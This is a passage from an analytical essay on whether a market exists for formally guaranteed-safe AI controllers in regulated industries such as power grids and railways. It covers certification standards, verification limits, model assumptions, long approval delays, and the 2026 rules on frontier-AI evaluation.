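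| Position of the authority | Yearly benefit without a guarantee | Yearly benefit with one | Value of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits no AI, with or without a guarantee | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Admits AI behind the conventional interlocking, and full control with a guarantee | £8 million | £10 million | £2 million |
| Admits AI only with a guarantee | £0 | £10 million | £10 million |
| Admits AI on ordinary test evidence | £10 million | £10 million | £0 |

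The guarantee has the full value of the AI only in the third row. The regulators' advice on separation and the lower grades of use in the ISO and IEC report point towards the second row. So does the work of Dalrymple and colleagues, who want a trustworthy backup to take over when the main controller leaves the conditions its guarantee covers. If engineers can build a conventional backup that is safe by itself, they may not need a guarantee for the AI in front of it. The guarantee is worth most where no simple device can tell a safe action from an unsafe one. Balancing a grid with a lot of wind power, storage and rooftop solar might be such a case, because an action that looks harmless at one substation can overload a line elsewhere.

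Technical limits on verification are less of an obstacle for controllers than for chatbots. Kolly and Segerie reported that the best methods could verify neural networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022. A million neurons could be enough for many control tasks, but is far too few for the language models that companies sell to the public. AI has also cut the cost of proof since 2022.

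### Evidence that authorities already know

An authority approves a product on the evidence it has agreed to accept. Airbus had been using proofs in place of some tests for nine years before DO-333 gave the industry a common standard. Those proofs covered ordinary C functions, which a tester could also have checked by hand. A proof about a neural network and a mathematical model of a power grid would be far less familiar to the people who sign the approval.

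Ammann acknowledges the difficulty, and says that a proof's value depends on how many parties are willing to act on it. A regulator accepting a vendor's safety case, for example, must also have good reason to believe that the proof concerns the system actually installed. Her programme includes research on this, and on certificates that an outsider can check without seeing confidential details. Until authorities accept such certificates, a supplier would have to pay for the guarantee on top of the learning assurance that EASA describes. Buyers would then be in the same position as avionics companies before DO-333.

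I think this objection is mostly about time. Canada's regulator accepted the mathematical inspection at Darlington even though the people doing it were still working out the method. EASA and Collins Aerospace have studied how formal methods could support learning assurance. But somebody has to pay for the first approval, and later applicants can benefit from it without sharing the cost. At Limerick, the American government covered about 30% of the cost of a similar first step. Publicly funded industrial demonstrations could have done the same for guaranteed AI, so ARIA's decision to drop them hurts this market more than the sum involved suggests.

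### A proof about a model

A guarantee applies only if the world behaves as its model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how such an assumption can fail in tests of self-driving cars. Once people get used to the cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and results from a million earlier miles would no longer apply. A formal proof would have the same weakness if its model of other drivers dated from before the change.

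Guarantees for AI systems rest on assumptions, as does the certification of aircraft and reactors, so the difference is one of degree. Moy and Ledinot wrote that avionics errors found in service tend to be in the requirements rather than the code. Still, the requirements for a pitch limiter fit on a page, and people have flown aircraft for over a century. A controller for thousands of substations needs a much bigger model, which also has to cover the weather. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will rest increasingly on the specification and the assumptions, which people still have to understand and audit.

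A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post doubted that anyone could use the approach to build a provably safe robot factory, which they thought a useful AI should at least be able to do. The commenter also doubted that a good enough simulation of the world would be as easy to make as the Large Hadron Collider, though Dalrymple had suggested it would cost less. But the commenter was judging the early plan, which needed a model of nearly everything that could end in catastrophe. Dalrymple's criteria for industrial uses were much narrower. They ruled out fields where scientists lack a solid understanding, where measurement is difficult, or where small differences at the start ruin any prediction. That left problems that are hard because they have, in his words, "a lot of moving parts".

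Those criteria remove much of the difficulty, but they also exclude many of the uses for which people most want machine learning. Neural networks are particularly good at perception, such as recognising a person on the track from a camera image. Nobody can define mathematically what counts as an image of a person, so there is nothing precise to prove. Where the physics is simple enough to model completely, ordinary software often does the job, and authorities already know how to approve it. Guaranteed-safe AI has its best chance in systems whose parts engineers understand but which are too large for conventional methods. Energy grids and supply chains fit this description, though supply chains seldom need a safety authority's approval.

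Dalrymple and Ammann both want monitors that compare what is happening with the model's predictions, so that the system can switch to a backup when the two diverge. That would make a faulty model less dangerous. It also raises again the question of why the operator shouldn't rely on the backup alone. The answer has to be that the AI does the work better most of the time.

### Few customers and long waits

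The industries that pay most for assurance are small markets by the standards of software companies. Most countries have one or two operators of the high-voltage grid, and the buyers of railway signalling are a few dozen national railways and some metros. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of guarantees to fall with each new system, but the railways' repeated approvals of the same train radio show how costs can stay high.

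A market with few customers can still be a good one if each customer gains a lot. Suppose a guaranteed controller brings a grid operator £300 million a year, within the range that ARIA was looking for, and the supplier can charge a tenth of that. The supplier would earn £30 million a year from one customer, enough to cover the budget of Safeguarded AI in two years.

The wait does more damage. Limerick's digital controls took more than four years to get from the federal grant to the licence amendment, though other industries had used the technology for decades. Railways used the 2011 edition of EN 50128 for 12 years before CENELEC approved its successor. The table shows what the supplier's £30 million a year would be worth today if it lasted for ever, at the discount rate in Dalrymple's model and at 20%, a plausible return for an investor in a risky new company to demand.

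| Start of sales | Value at 5.33% | Value at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Now | £563 million | £150 million |
| In five years | £434 million | £60 million |
| In ten years | £335 million | £24 million |

A government that expects a ten-year wait could still justify spending £59 million on the first system, but a private investor couldn't, even if certain of the sale. These figures are invented, but they show how real demand can fail to attract a supplier. Companies such as Siemens or Collins Aerospace, which already sell to these industries and can finance the work from other products, are better placed to wait than a start-up.

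ARIA's programme runs for about three and a half years, and its first thesis aimed at production use within that time, a much shorter timetable than these industries have. Supply chains and clinical trials might have made this possible, because most of their decisions don't need prior approval from a safety authority. For the same reason, results in those areas can't show whether a guarantee would persuade an authority to admit AI.

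### The AI assurance that companies buy in 2026

Laws on the most capable AI models are creating a separate market, so far for disclosure and evaluation. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and explain how far they use outside assessors, though they don't have to hire any. An earlier Californian bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

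Many leading developers have signed the European Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories with the most capable models promise to evaluate them for dangerous abilities and, with some exceptions, to let independent evaluators test them too. Until harmonised standards replace the code, signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, much as a signalling supplier can use EN 50716. The Commission has been able to fine developers under these parts of the Act since August 2026, so the code is voluntary in roughly the sense that DO-178C is.

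Companies that buy evaluations under these rules get evidence that somebody competent looked for problems, which is closer to a level C test record than to a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues consider such evaluations useful but too weak for the most capable systems. Nobody yet has a world model for a chatbot that millions of people use for all kinds of purposes, so no supplier can sell developers a guarantee. Their purchases of evaluations therefore don't show that they would refuse one.

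Their purchases show which suppliers are gaining experience and official recognition. Evaluators are learning what the Commission will accept, and the committees that write the harmonised standards will probably start from the evaluators' methods. A company that later offers a guarantee for a narrower AI system would have to persuade those committees to give credit for it, as Airbus and the rest of the avionics industry did with DO-333.
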